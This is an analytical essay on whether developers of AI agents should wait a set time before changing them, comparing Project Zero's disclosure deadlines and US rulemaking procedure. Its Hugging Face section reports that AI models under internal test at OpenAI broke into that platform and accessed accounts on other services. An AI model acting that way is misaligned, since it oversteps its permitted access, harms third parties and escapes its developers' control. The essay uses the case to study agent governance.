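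In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images posted by Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated over three million sexualised images in an 11-day period, including images of men and children.

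On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the date as 9 January.) On 14 January X announced that it would stop the account from undressing real people. These restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app or website. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reports tests in which nine reporters found that the chatbot still produced sexualized images, even when they warned it that the people shown hadn't consented. The public account had stopped producing these images in large numbers, but the fix was still incomplete nearly four weeks after the first restriction.

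xAI and X were free to act at once, so no time lock caused any of this, but a mandatory wait would have made it worse. The lower estimate comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If that pace had continued, delaying the first restriction by two days would have added 400,000 images, and delaying it by seven days would have added 1.4 million. These figures are rough because demand might have faded by itself or grown further.

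The override delay would not have benefited the victims. The women in these pictures had often never used Grok, so they couldn't protect themselves by leaving it, and they couldn't stop strangers from submitting their photographs. The case for a long delay is therefore weaker for an agent that can seriously harm third parties.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The usual override delay wouldn't have applied, because the models were being tested, not used by customers. But the dates of the incident give some idea of how quickly an autonomous agent can do damage.

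The attack took place on 11 July, and Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In later updates to that statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services. It had imposed strict controls on its own systems while it repaired them, accepting that this would slow its research, and had deactivated the unreleased model involved.

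The full explanations, OpenAI's technical report and an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, did not come out until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July.

If a similar agent were deployed and only its developer could stop it, making the developer wait two days to respond could let the agent run twice as long after detection as this attack did. A seven-day delay would be far worse, unless someone had emergency powers to skip the wait.

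### How long different repairs take to make

Changing an agent's instructions is the fastest repair. OpenAI did this within a day of becoming sure of the flaw, though the new instructions only reduced the problem. Restoring an earlier version took about another day, and that works only if the flaw came in with a recent update and the old version is still available.

A filter blocks certain requests or outputs without changing the model. The restrictions on Grok were roughly filters, and X announced the main one nine days after the regulator made contact. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that time went into engineering. The Reuters tests also show that a restriction can block one way of triggering a flaw while others still work.

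Retraining is slower, taking weeks rather than hours. In the year or so to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks, and each involved new training. A targeted repair might take less time, since each of these updates bundled many changes.

These differences matter because the delay can start at different times. If engineering takes E days and the delay lasts D days, then

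delay starts when the repair is ready: repair takes effect after E + D days

delay starts when the developer finds the flaw: repair takes effect after E or D days, whichever is longer

If a delay of D days starts when the repair is ready, it always adds D days. If it starts when the flaw is discovered and the repair takes E days to engineer, it adds only D − E days, or nothing if E is greater than D. The next table shows the days added when the delay starts at discovery, using illustrative engineering times.

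| Type of repair | Engineering time | 2-day delay | 7-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction change | 1 day | 1 | 6 | 29 | 89 |
| Filter | 5 days | 0 | 2 | 25 | 85 |
| Retraining | 45 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

A 30-day delay would cause no extra harm if a flaw takes 45 days of retraining to fix and the developer announces the change on the day it finds the flaw.

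An ordinary time lock stores a finished change, but on the first day there isn't one. The developer can announce only that a repair is coming. This gives counterparties time to leave but nothing to test, and attackers may also learn from it that there is a flaw to look for. One solution is to give two notices, the first announcing the coming repair at once and the second publishing the finished version a few days before it takes effect. If the required delay is D days, retraining takes E days and counterparties need J days to judge the new version, the repair takes effect after D days or E + J days, whichever is longer. With a 30-day delay, 45 days of retraining and five days for judging, the repair takes effect after 50 days, instead of the 75 it would take if the delay started only when the repair was ready.

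A developer could also abuse early notice by constantly announcing vague repairs, so that it always had an old notice to cite when it wanted to make a change quickly. To prevent this, each notice would have to describe the repair narrowly enough for others to check that the finished version does nothing else, and expire if the developer doesn't deliver the repair.

Early notice helps least with instruction changes, because they take little time to make. With a seven-day delay, early notice would save only one day on a repair like the one OpenAI made that Sunday night.

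## What does the 90-day disclosure deadline teach?

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software usually reports it to the company privately. Publishing the flaw at once would let attackers use it before a repair exists, but waiting for the company's permission to publish would give the company little reason to hurry. A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the researcher keeps quiet only for a fixed period.

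The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. According to its disclosure FAQ (Project Zero, 2019), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws at all. Evidence was also growing that attackers were finding the same flaws themselves, so keeping quiet did not keep users safe.

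### How Project Zero arrived at its numbers

Google extended the deadline to the rest of the company in February 2015 and compared it with those of other organisations. CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, allowed vendors 45 days. Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120. Google called its deadline "middle-of-the-road" and thought it reasonable for the state of the industry at the time, but gave no calculation to support it.

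The same announcement added a 14-day grace period. Some vendors release fixes on a monthly schedule, and one had a release due two days after its deadline. A vendor gets the extra time only if it commits to releasing its fix within those 14 days, so a vendor that expects to need more than 104 days in total gets no extension. Google also moved any deadline that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working day.

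At first, Project Zero could publish the details of a flaw as soon as the vendor released a fix, but some vendors objected that most users hadn't installed it yet. Willis (2020) announced a one-year trial in which Project Zero would wait the full 90 days, however early the fix came. A vendor that fixed a flaw in 20 days would give its users 70 days to install the fix, and Project Zero hoped this would encourage vendors to work faster.

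Willis (2021) reported that it led to no significant shift in how long vendors took, and that vendors kept complaining about early publication. The 90 days had to cover both making the fix and installing it, so Project Zero set a separate period for each. Under the new "90+30" rule, a vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero withholds the details for 30 days after the release while users install the fix. For example, if a flaw is fixed on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If the flaw is still unfixed on day 90 and the vendor has no grace period, Project Zero publishes them immediately.

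If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has only seven days to fix it, with up to three days' grace. If the vendor meets that deadline, it still gets the 30 days for installation.

Willis described 90+30 as a starting point that most vendors could meet and that the team would gradually shorten. A move to 84+28 seemed likely for 2022, partly because multiples of seven make weekend deadlines less likely. But Project Zero still has a 90+30 policy. *Reporting Transparency*, its public list of reports, shows a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws reported on 30 October 2026, 90 days earlier. A developer that picks an override delay as a starting point should expect it to still be in place years later.

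### How often vendors meet the deadline

In the 2020 account, vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported under the deadline. The FAQ gives 96.9% for the 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025. That figure includes 238 flaws that vendors fixed during the grace period. They fixed the other 1,629, about 85% of the total, within 90 days.

By 3 November, the 90 days had run out for 46 of the 2026 reports on the public list. Vendors had closed 37 of these (80%) within 90 days and another three within 104 days. Six were still open. One of those was only two days late, and the other five concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones. The sample is small, and "closed" can include reports that a vendor decided not to fix.

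Project Zero believes that deadlines have made vendors faster. It says that one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, and that another now releases security updates twice as often. These are the team's own observations, with no comparison group, and the industry may have improved for other reasons. The team also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

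Google's early figures also need careful reading. In 2015, Google said that vendors had fixed 95% of recent flaws within 90 days, but it counted only the 73 that Project Zero had both reported and seen fixed since 1 October 2014. A flaw still open after four months would not have been counted.

### The economics of a deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how a body acting in the public interest should choose the deadline. The body first sets a protected period, during which it keeps the flaw secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. A faster patch costs more to develop, and the vendor bears all of this cost but only some of the harm to users. In simplified form,

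vendor's cost = development cost + λ × harm to users

society's cost = development cost + harm to users

where λ is the share of the harm that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales. Since λ is normally less than 1, the vendor tends to patch later than would be best for society.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a secret flaw does €10,000 of harm a day until it is patched, that the vendor bears a quarter of that harm, and that developing the patch costs €20.25 million divided by the number of days spent on it. The vendor's own costs are lowest if it takes 90 days, while the total cost to society is lowest at 45.

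| Patch released after | Development cost | Harm to users | Vendor's cost | Society's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | €450,000 | €450,000 | €562,500 | €900,000 |
| 90 days | €225,000 | €900,000 | €450,000 | €1,125,000 |

Suppose the body will publish the flaw on day 45, and that publication raises the harm to €50,000 a day because more attackers learn of the flaw. Each day the vendor is late would then cost it €12,500, while an extra day of development would save it only about €10,000, so the vendor meets the deadline.

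A much shorter deadline would backfire, because a deadline helps only if the vendor can meet it at a cost it is willing to pay. If the body published on day 20, the vendor would still find it cheapest to release the patch on about day 40. The flaw would be public and unrepaired for about 20 days, and the harm to users would be €1.2 million instead of €450,000.

Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch. In their model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature. Such workarounds favour a shorter period, because publication now helps those users. But workarounds can also raise the total harm, with the added harm falling on users who don't have one. Leaving an AI agent is a similar workaround, so an early announcement could help the counterparties who can leave and endanger those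 who can't.

An override delay doesn't put this pressure on the developer. If the delay starts when the repair is ready, each day saved on engineering still brings the repair forward by a day, so the developer has about as much reason to hurry as before. If the delay starts when the developer finds the flaw, that reason can disappear. With a 30-day delay, a developer gains nothing by finishing in five days instead of 25. Starting the delay at discovery reduces the harm from waiting, but engineers then know they have a month to finish the repair.

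### A longest wait and a shortest wait

A disclosure deadline limits how long a vendor may take to fix a flaw before the public hears of it, whereas an override delay sets the minimum time a developer must wait before applying a finished fix.

| | Disclosure deadline | Override delay |
|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when | a researcher privately reports the flaw | the developer publicly announces the change |
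| During the wait, the flaw is known to | the vendor, the researcher and anyone who found it independently | potentially anyone who studies the announcement |
| A repair that is ready early | can take effect at once | has to wait |
| A longer period | gives a slow vendor more time | keeps even a fast developer's repair out of use |

In spring 2026, the developers of FreeType, a software library that draws fonts, closed four of Project Zero's reports within four days, one of them on the day it arrived. The 90-day deadline didn't delay them, but a 90-day override delay would have held up any repairs among these for another three months.

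### When the announcement reveals the flaw

Project Zero treats the release of a patch's source code as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even if nobody labels it as a security fix. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, or by taking the finished program apart if they don't have the source code. In ordinary software, users can protect themselves by installing the patch before attackers exploit the flaw, but under an override delay nobody can install it until the wait is over.

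In the earlier example, a flaw had a constant 2% daily chance of causing irreversible harm, or 13% over seven days. If the announcement reveals the flaw and raises the daily chance to 20%, the chance over seven days becomes 79%. Cutting the delay to two days would lower that to 36%, still well above 13%. With these invented figures, keeping the flaw secret reduces the risk more than cutting five days off the delay.

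How much an announcement reveals to attackers depends on the repair. If a developer publishes a new instruction to ignore a certain phrase, attackers learn which phrase to try. Publishing a filter creates the same problem. Retraining reveals less, because it is much harder to work out from a model's numerical weights what the developer was trying to correct. But counterparties need to test the new version against the old one, and if the developer lets them, an attacker posing as a customer can run the same tests.

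An early notice reveals less if it states only that a repair is coming. Project Zero has been trying something similar since 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis explained that repairs were often slow to reach users because one company's code sits inside another's product. A phone maker, for example, might not know that it needs a fix from its chip supplier. The notice contains no technical details, and Willis expected it to be no real help to attackers.

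In *Project Zero – Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a discussion of the trial on the forum Hacker News, one participant doubted this. libpng, a library for reading images, had received 41 changes in the previous three months, and at least 25 of them didn't touch the code, so an attacker who knew that one of the changes fixed a flaw would have had at most 16 to check. Another participant replied that a warning would let customers put an exposed product behind a firewall until the fix arrived. Some worried that crowds would harass volunteer maintainers, and others praised the older habit of posting only a cryptographic fingerprint of the report.

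In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A commenter replied that half the flaws on the first list were in Google's own products.

A notice that doesn't describe the coming change probably helps attackers less with an AI agent than with libpng, as long as the developer keeps the agent's code and instructions private. But a counterparty who gets such a notice can't tell whether the developer is fixing a flaw or planning to betray them.

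*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor whose update reveals the flaw to a hacker, while users decide whether the update is worth installing. It concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. This makes sense because secrecy does little to protect users if the hacker would soon have found the flaw anyway. As searching gets easier, an announcement tells attackers less that they couldn't have found, but users are also in more danger from the start while they wait for a repair.

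### Has AI made 90 days too long?

In 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argued that AI had made flaws so easy to find that the 90-day disclosure deadline no longer worked. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Anand rejects four assumptions behind the deadline: that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who has found it, that anyone else will be slow to find it, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack.

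Anand reported a flaw that let a website's customers take goods without paying, then learned that ten other people had reported it in about six weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90 day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* cites another specialist, Dorsky, who now sees waves of duplicate reports within days. If so many honest researchers can find the same flaw, some dishonest ones probably can too.

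The claim about speed comes from an experiment with React, a popular framework for building websites. In *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, Anand says it took 30 minutes to turn a public patch into a working exploit, a program that attacks through the flaw the patch fixes. AI did most of the work. The exploit could only make a test application stop responding, and Anand ran it on a personal machine. Stealing data from a well-defended company would presumably take longer, but turning a patch into an exploit used to take skilled people days or weeks, even for simple flaws.

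Anand's other evidence is two flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Both let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. For the first, Copy Fail, a researcher had an idea about where to look, and an AI tool then searched that part of the system in about an hour. Researchers disclosed the flaw on 29 April 2026. Linux's developers had a patch, but attackers were using the flaw within days.

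In the second case, Dirty Frag, an embargo (an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date) failed. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaw at the end of April, and on 7 May agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to wait five more days. Within hours, an unrelated party published details of part of it. Kim consulted the distributors and then released the rest, including a working exploit, before any of them had a patch ready. Microsoft saw limited attacks within 24 hours. It isn't clear how much AI contributed, because Kim had already submitted patches in public, where anyone could study them.

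Anand wants vendors to fix critical flaws immediately, and thinks it is the vendor's own problem if it can't do so within a week. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who is similarly alarmed and calls for faster repairs, large-scale coordination of patches, and investment in automated repair. Two commenters on the post were more sceptical, though neither offered data. One argued that AI was mostly finding familiar kinds of flaw that vendors had neglected for years, so the surge in reports would subside once vendors had cleared the backlog. The other thought that stolen passwords were a bigger problem than software flaws.

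Anand's two claims apply to different periods. If many people find the same flaw at once, secrecy protects users less, which is a reason to shorten the 90 days. The 30-minute exploit is a threat only once a patch is public, so it is a reason to install patches sooner but little evidence of how long vendors need to write them. Of the 46 reports from 2026 whose deadline had passed, vendors closed only five within a week. Unless vendors had worked much faster, a one-week deadline would have made most of the other flaws public before they were fixed. This could do more harm than a longer wait, as in the 20-day example.

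Fast exploits are a worse problem for override delays than for software patches, because a vendor can urge its customers to install a patch immediately, while a developer bound by a seven-day delay can only warn people not to use the agent. If the announcement reveals the flaw and attackers need 30 minutes to develop an exploit, they can use it for nearly the whole week. A 24-hour delay would still leave them more than 23 hours.

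### What carries over

Project Zero sets its deadline in advance, publishes it and applies it to every vendor. It also lists its exceptions, which by July 2025 came to 10 out of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors. A developer should similarly publish its override delay and every departure from it, because a counterparty can't plan around a number that the developer adjusts case by case. Joseph Carson, a security specialist, objected in Security Magazine to treating all flaws alike when they carry different risks. His objection supports publishing several defaults in advance, as a tiered delay does, rather than deciding each case as it comes up.

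The shorter period for flaws under attack also makes sense for AI agents, because each day of waiting does more harm during an attack. But Project Zero decides whether a flaw qualifies, and it usually has no product of its own at stake. A developer that could shorten its own delay by reporting an attack would have a reason to report attacks too readily, so counterparties would need evidence they could check. Even Project Zero has found the seven-day deadline hard to enforce. Four of its ten exceptions were for flaws under active attack, and three of those lasted around 100 days.

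Bounded extensions are worth copying too. Project Zero's 14-day grace period lets a vendor finish a repair, whereas extending an override delay would give counterparties more time to leave but keep a finished repair out of use. The limit therefore matters even more for an override delay. A developer could allow one extension of a fixed length if somebody requests it, with reasons, before the original delay ends. The developer should expect people to use the extension, since about one in eight of the fixes that vendors made in time since February 2015 came during the grace period.

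The 90-day figure doesn't apply to override delays, because Project Zero chose it to give vendors time to write repairs. An override delay has to give counterparties time to notice a change, judge it and leave, and there is no reason to expect that to take equally long. Project Zero's 30 days for installing a patch are a closer match, because they give outsiders time to react to a change. But a user who installs the patch on the first day is safe from the flaw for the other 29, whereas a 30-day override delay would keep a repair from everyone until it ended.

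## What do notice-and-comment periods teach?

Government regulators use waiting periods to protect the people a change will affect, so these periods resemble an override delay more closely than disclosure deadlines do. A US regulator that wants to change a binding rule must normally publish its proposal, consider objections and then give people time to prepare.

The procedure comes from section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes four main steps.

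1. The regulator publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the law that authorises it.
2. Anyone interested can send in written data, views or arguments.
3. The regulator considers the comments and publishes a final rule, with a short statement of its basis and purpose.
4. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later.

The regulator has to go through the same steps to amend or repeal a rule. The statute doesn't set a length for the comment period, but under Executive Order 12866, which has governed White House review of significant rules since 1993, the period should be at least 60 days in most cases.

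The Congressional Review Act adds a longer wait for "major" rules, such as those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. They generally can't take effect until 60 days after publication or delivery to Congress, whichever is later, which gives Congress a chance to reject them. The 30-day wait runs at the same time, so

shortest time from proposal to effect = comment period + time to answer comments + final wait

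For a major rule with the usual comment period, this comes to 120 days plus the time the regulator takes to answer the comments.

### Objecting and adjusting

People can change a decision during the comment period, and the wait afterward gives them time to adjust to it. A 1992 court case treated the two requirements separately. The Department of Agriculture had limited how many navel oranges could go to market each week, on the advice of a committee that revised its forecasts until the last moment. According to the 2016 edition of the Congressional Research Service report, the court excused the Department from the 30-day wait because nobody could set a sensible limit a month ahead, but not from taking comments, which it could have invited every week.

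Courts also treat skipping the wait differently from skipping the comments. When a regulator skipped only the 30-day wait, two courts held that the right remedy was to suspend the rule for 30 days and then let it take effect. Courts usually annul a rule if the regulator skipped the comments, because they can't tell what the comments would have changed.

There is some evidence that comments change rules. GAO, Congress's audit office, surveyed 52 offices that write rules, and almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2020). The offices were describing their own work, and the survey doesn't show how often comments led to changes or how much difference the changes made.

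A software time lock gives people time to adjust, but it is poorly suited to collecting comments. It stores a finished change, so an objector can at most persuade the developer to cancel it, and a revised version has to start the wait again. A developer that wants useful comments should therefore collect them before queuing the change.

### The good cause exception

A regulator can skip the comment stage if it finds, for good cause, that it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It can also skip the 30-day wait for good cause. In both cases it must publish its reasons with the rule. Some courts ask for less justification when a regulator skips only the wait, and weigh the rule's urgency against people's need for time to prepare.

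"Unnecessary" covers minor corrections and cases where the regulator has no choice about what to do. The other two grounds mostly concern emergencies. For example, a court let the Federal Aviation Administration impose safety rules on Hawaiian helicopter tours without notice, after seven fatal accidents in nine months.

Courts want evidence of a specific harm, and they distrust regulators that were slow to act. The Supreme Court accepted an emergency COVID-19 rule that had taken two months to prepare, but lower courts have rejected claims of urgency from regulators that had waited six to eight months. Cost alone rarely justifies skipping the comment period. In 2012 a court rejected a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued without prior comment to rescue one engine manufacturer, because almost every rule costs somebody money.

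A developer that wants an exception to its waiting period could likewise be required to describe the harm and state when it found the flaw. The test for slowness is harder to copy, because refusing the exception to a developer that has ignored a dangerous flaw for six months leaves the flaw in place and hurts the developer's counterparties. It would be better to allow the repair and penalise the developer in some other way.

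The statute also waives the 30-day wait for a rule that "relieves a restriction", according to the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. This makes sense for the people who were restricted, who need little time to prepare for more freedom, but other people may have relied on the restriction. For example, a developer that lets its booking agent share customers' documents with more hotels has removed a restriction on the agent, and the customers may well want a warning.

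### When notice causes the harm

During the 1970s oil crisis, regulators imposed price controls without notice, and courts allowed it. Sellers who knew a price freeze was coming would have rushed to raise their prices first, and sellers who expected an increase might have held back oil.

Courts have been less willing to accept this argument elsewhere. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against regulators, rejected a regulator's claim that gas pipeline companies would rush to build before stricter rules took effect. The court said that sellers can change prices quickly but construction projects take a long time to plan, and that the regulator had offered no evidence of a rush. Another court pointed out that advance notice often causes some temporary increase in the activity a rule will restrict, so if this always counted as good cause for skipping notice,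 little would remain of the requirement to give it.

The same dispute arose in September 2025, when the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued a rule, effective immediately, that restricted commercial driving licences for some foreign drivers. According to Trucksafe, the agency argued that advance notice could set off a surge of applications from drivers who were about to become ineligible.

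In November the D.C. Circuit (2025) found that the challengers would probably win. The regulator had cited public safety but conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence linking a driver's home country to safety. One judge dissented and would have accepted the expected surge as good cause, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

People who exploit a flaw in an AI agent can act even faster than sellers can change their prices. If announcing a repair would show people how to exploit the flaw, the developer has a good reason to repair it first and explain afterwards. The developer has less reason to do so if it only fears that customers will rush to sign contracts on the old terms, because it can refuse to honour agreements made after the announcement.

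### Acting first and taking comments later

A regulator that claims good cause often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once. The regulator then accepts comments and is supposed to replace the interim rule with a final version.

When regulators issue a rule first and ask for comments afterward, they often don't follow up. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined 123 major rules that regulators had issued without a proposal stage between 2003 and 2010. The regulators asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of those they never answered the comments or issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26, which defined "pre-existing condition" for a health insurance law, drew 4,627 comments. According to a later count cited by the Congressional Research Service, regulators never replaced 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% under President Trump in his first term.

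Courts tend to excuse regulators for skipping advance notice if they later finish the comment process. In 2020 the Supreme Court treated a request for comments on an interim rule as much the same as a request made before an ordinary rule. Some lower courts had previously doubted that a regulator would listen to comments once it had made its decision.

An interim rule can have much of its effect before a court reviews it, as a recent case about steel mills shows. On 3 July 2025 the EPA gave the mills more time to meet pollution standards. It skipped notice, claiming good cause because the deadlines were close and the mills couldn't meet them. Environmental groups sued. The EPA took comments and issued a final rule in December that kept the new deadlines. In *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Rao, 2026), the D.C. Circuit held on 17 July 2026 that the final rule had superseded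 the complaint about notice and that the new deadlines were lawful. By then the mills had had the extra time for more than a year, and the court never decided whether the EPA had been entitled to skip notice.

The court suspended the truck rule after about six weeks, but the regulator kept collecting comments. It had received more than 8,000 by 28 November, according to Transport Topics' *Appeals Court Pauses Challenge to FMCSA CDL Rule*, and it issued a final version of the rule in February 2026.

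Regulators also use direct final rules, which take effect after a comment period unless somebody objects. Oldham (2026) says in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* that regulators traditionally withdrew such a rule after a single adverse comment, and that by 1999 the EPA had never faced a legal challenge to one.

The case concerned a 2024 rule on cookers, issued under a special law that let the Department of Energy judge whether an objection was serious enough. Several states objected on the last day of a 110-day comment period. The Department decided that their objections gave it no reasonable basis for withdrawing the rule, the states sued, and the court sided with them in August 2026.

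For an AI agent, a direct final rule would suit routine changes that the developer expects nobody to oppose. It would work poorly for repairs, because anyone who benefits from a flaw could keep it in place by objecting.

### How often regulators skip notice

GAO's 2012 study estimated that regulators issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010 without proposing them first. Regulators claimed good cause, an exception meant mainly for emergencies and trivial corrections, for 77% of these major rules and 61% of the others, so they used it for about 27% of all rules in each group. Many of these uses were probably legitimate, since thousands of rules a year deal with routine administration.

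Agencies issued about 31% of final rules without notice and comment between 20 January and 31 July 2025, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists count cited in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026). This share is no higher than GAO's figures, although the two counts may not have used the same method. Hart-Curran and Kranz object mainly to the kinds of rules for which the administration has claimed exceptions.

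On 9 April 2025 President Trump told regulators to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* argues that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. It lists ten rulings for regulators to apply and tells them to publish a brief statement of reasons with each repeal.

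A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog replies that the second reason is a bare assertion of the kind courts routinely reject. In 1982, an appeals court held that it is worth having the public comment on whether a regulator's own rules are defective. The law is more favourable to a regulator when a court has already struck down the rule, but even then the exception is narrow.

Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few regulators had used the memorandum's theory by June 2026. They also report that in 2025 a Texas court rejected a similar claim that the government doesn't have to take comments on a new reading of a statute. In 2026 a court in Washington annulled parts of an interim rule on immigration appeals, though that case concerned the exceptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs. The government has appealed.

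A developer could use the memorandum's tactic by calling any behaviour it dislikes a flaw and the change a repair. Suppose a shopping agent recommends cheap products and its developer earns more from expensive ones. The developer might call this a "bias towards low prices" and fix it at once. Counterparties need a chance to dispute whether the behaviour was a flaw, unless somebody independent, such as a court, has already decided that it was.

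### Notice to foreign trading partners

The World Trade Organization has rules to protect outsiders who have no vote in the country making a regulation. Under Article 2.9 of its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a country planning certain product regulations that could significantly affect trade must notify the other members while it can still amend the regulations. It must allow a reasonable time for written comments, discuss them on request and take them into account.

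The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* uses new requirements for refrigerators as an example. The WTO's committee recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments, during which the country pauses adoption of the rule. A second wait begins after the country publishes the final rule. NIST, the US standards institute, says this wait should normally last at least six months, unless the delay would defeat the rule's purpose.

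| | Time for comments | Wait after the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| US, most significant rules | usually 60 days | at least 30 days |
| US, major rules | usually 60 days | generally at least 60 days |
| WTO, product rules | at least 60 days | normally six months |

The comment periods are almost the same length, but the waits after the final rule differ greatly. Reading a proposal and writing a response takes about as long whatever the subject, but a factory that has to redesign its refrigerators needs far longer to adjust than a company that only has to change a form. This supports calculating an override delay from what counterparties have to do, by adding up the time they need to notice the change, judge it and leave.

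The Agreement also lets a country skip the earlier steps, if necessary, when it faces an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security. But when it adopts the rule, it must immediately notify the other countries, explain the problem and let them comment.

### Which changes to an agent need comments?

Comments are worth the time when counterparties know something the developer doesn't and the developer could still change its mind. Suppose the developer of the invoice-checking agent wants it to reject every invoice without an order number. Customers might reply that their electricity bills never have one, and the developer could add an exception before the agent started rejecting those bills. New rules about what the agent refuses to do, or whom it shares data with, are also good candidates for comment.

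For other changes, customers need time to adjust but not a chance to comment. If an outside supplier is about to retire the model behind an agent, comments can't keep the model available, but customers still have to test the replacement. The same is true when the law dictates every detail of a change.

Taking comments can make the wait much longer. The firm in the earlier example needed nine days to notice a change, test the new version and move to another supplier. If the developer first takes comments for 14 days and spends five days answering them, the change takes effect 28 days after the proposal instead of nine. The developer can't count the comment period towards the nine days, because the firm would be testing a version that might still change. These durations are invented, but a developer that takes comments on every change will be slow to improve its agent.

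### An exception with reasons and later comments

Suppose a booking agent sends out passport scans whenever a message contains a certain phrase. Following the model of an interim final rule, the developer would install a filter at once and publish a statement the same day. In it, the developer would explain when it found the flaw, what harm it expected if it waited out the normal delay, what evidence it had, and which kinds of request the filter affects. The developer would withhold the phrase until it was confident the filter worked.

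Counterparties would then have, say, 14 days to comment. Some might report that the filter also blocks genuine visa applications. The developer would have to answer them and either confirm the filter or announce a better one, which would take effect after the normal delay.

The unanswered comments in GAO's sample suggest that a promise to respond later isn't enough. A bill introduced in the previous US Congress would have made interim rules expire after 180 days unless the regulator had started the ordinary procedure. Letting a repair expire automatically could bring the flaw back. Instead, until a developer has answered the comments, it might be allowed to use the exception only for further repairs to the same flaw.

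### What a developer lacks

A court can annul a regulator's rule if it isn't persuaded that the reasons are good. A developer may have no outside reviewer, so it could publish false reasons, ignore every comment and keep the change. Regulators claimed the good-cause exception for more than a quarter of rules even though courts could overrule them, so a developer that judges its own emergencies would probably use the exception at least as freely.

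A time lock is better than a court at enforcing a wait, because it stops the change before it takes effect. But it can't judge whether a stated emergency is real or whether the developer has considered the comments. For that, counterparties could insist in their contracts on an independent arbitrator with access to the developer's evidence. The arbitrator would need to act quickly. In the steel case, the judges took a year to rule on an interim measure that the regulator had already replaced.

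Public comment also requires a problem that is safe to discuss in public. Srinivasan (2025) describes a rule that the US Transportation Security Administration proposed in 2020 to stop airport workers from helping to smuggle weapons onto aircraft. The agency didn't publish the proposal or invite public comments. Publicly discussing how workers could get around the existing checks might have helped a smuggler.

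A 60-day comment period on the repair of a flaw in an AI agent would likewise give attackers two months to use whatever the proposal revealed, and they may need only half an hour to write an exploit. The developer can first ask a few trusted testers to comment in private, but they may miss problems that its other customers would have noticed, so the developer should still take public comments once the repair is in place.

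## Should different changes wait for different lengths of time?

Most counterparties would want a filter that stops an agent from leaking passport scans to take effect immediately, but they would want a month's warning of a redesign that steers customers towards expensive hotels. A tiered delay sets a different wait for each kind of change. The developer needs a way to sort changes that doesn't depend on the developer's good faith.

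### L2BEAT's upgrade rules

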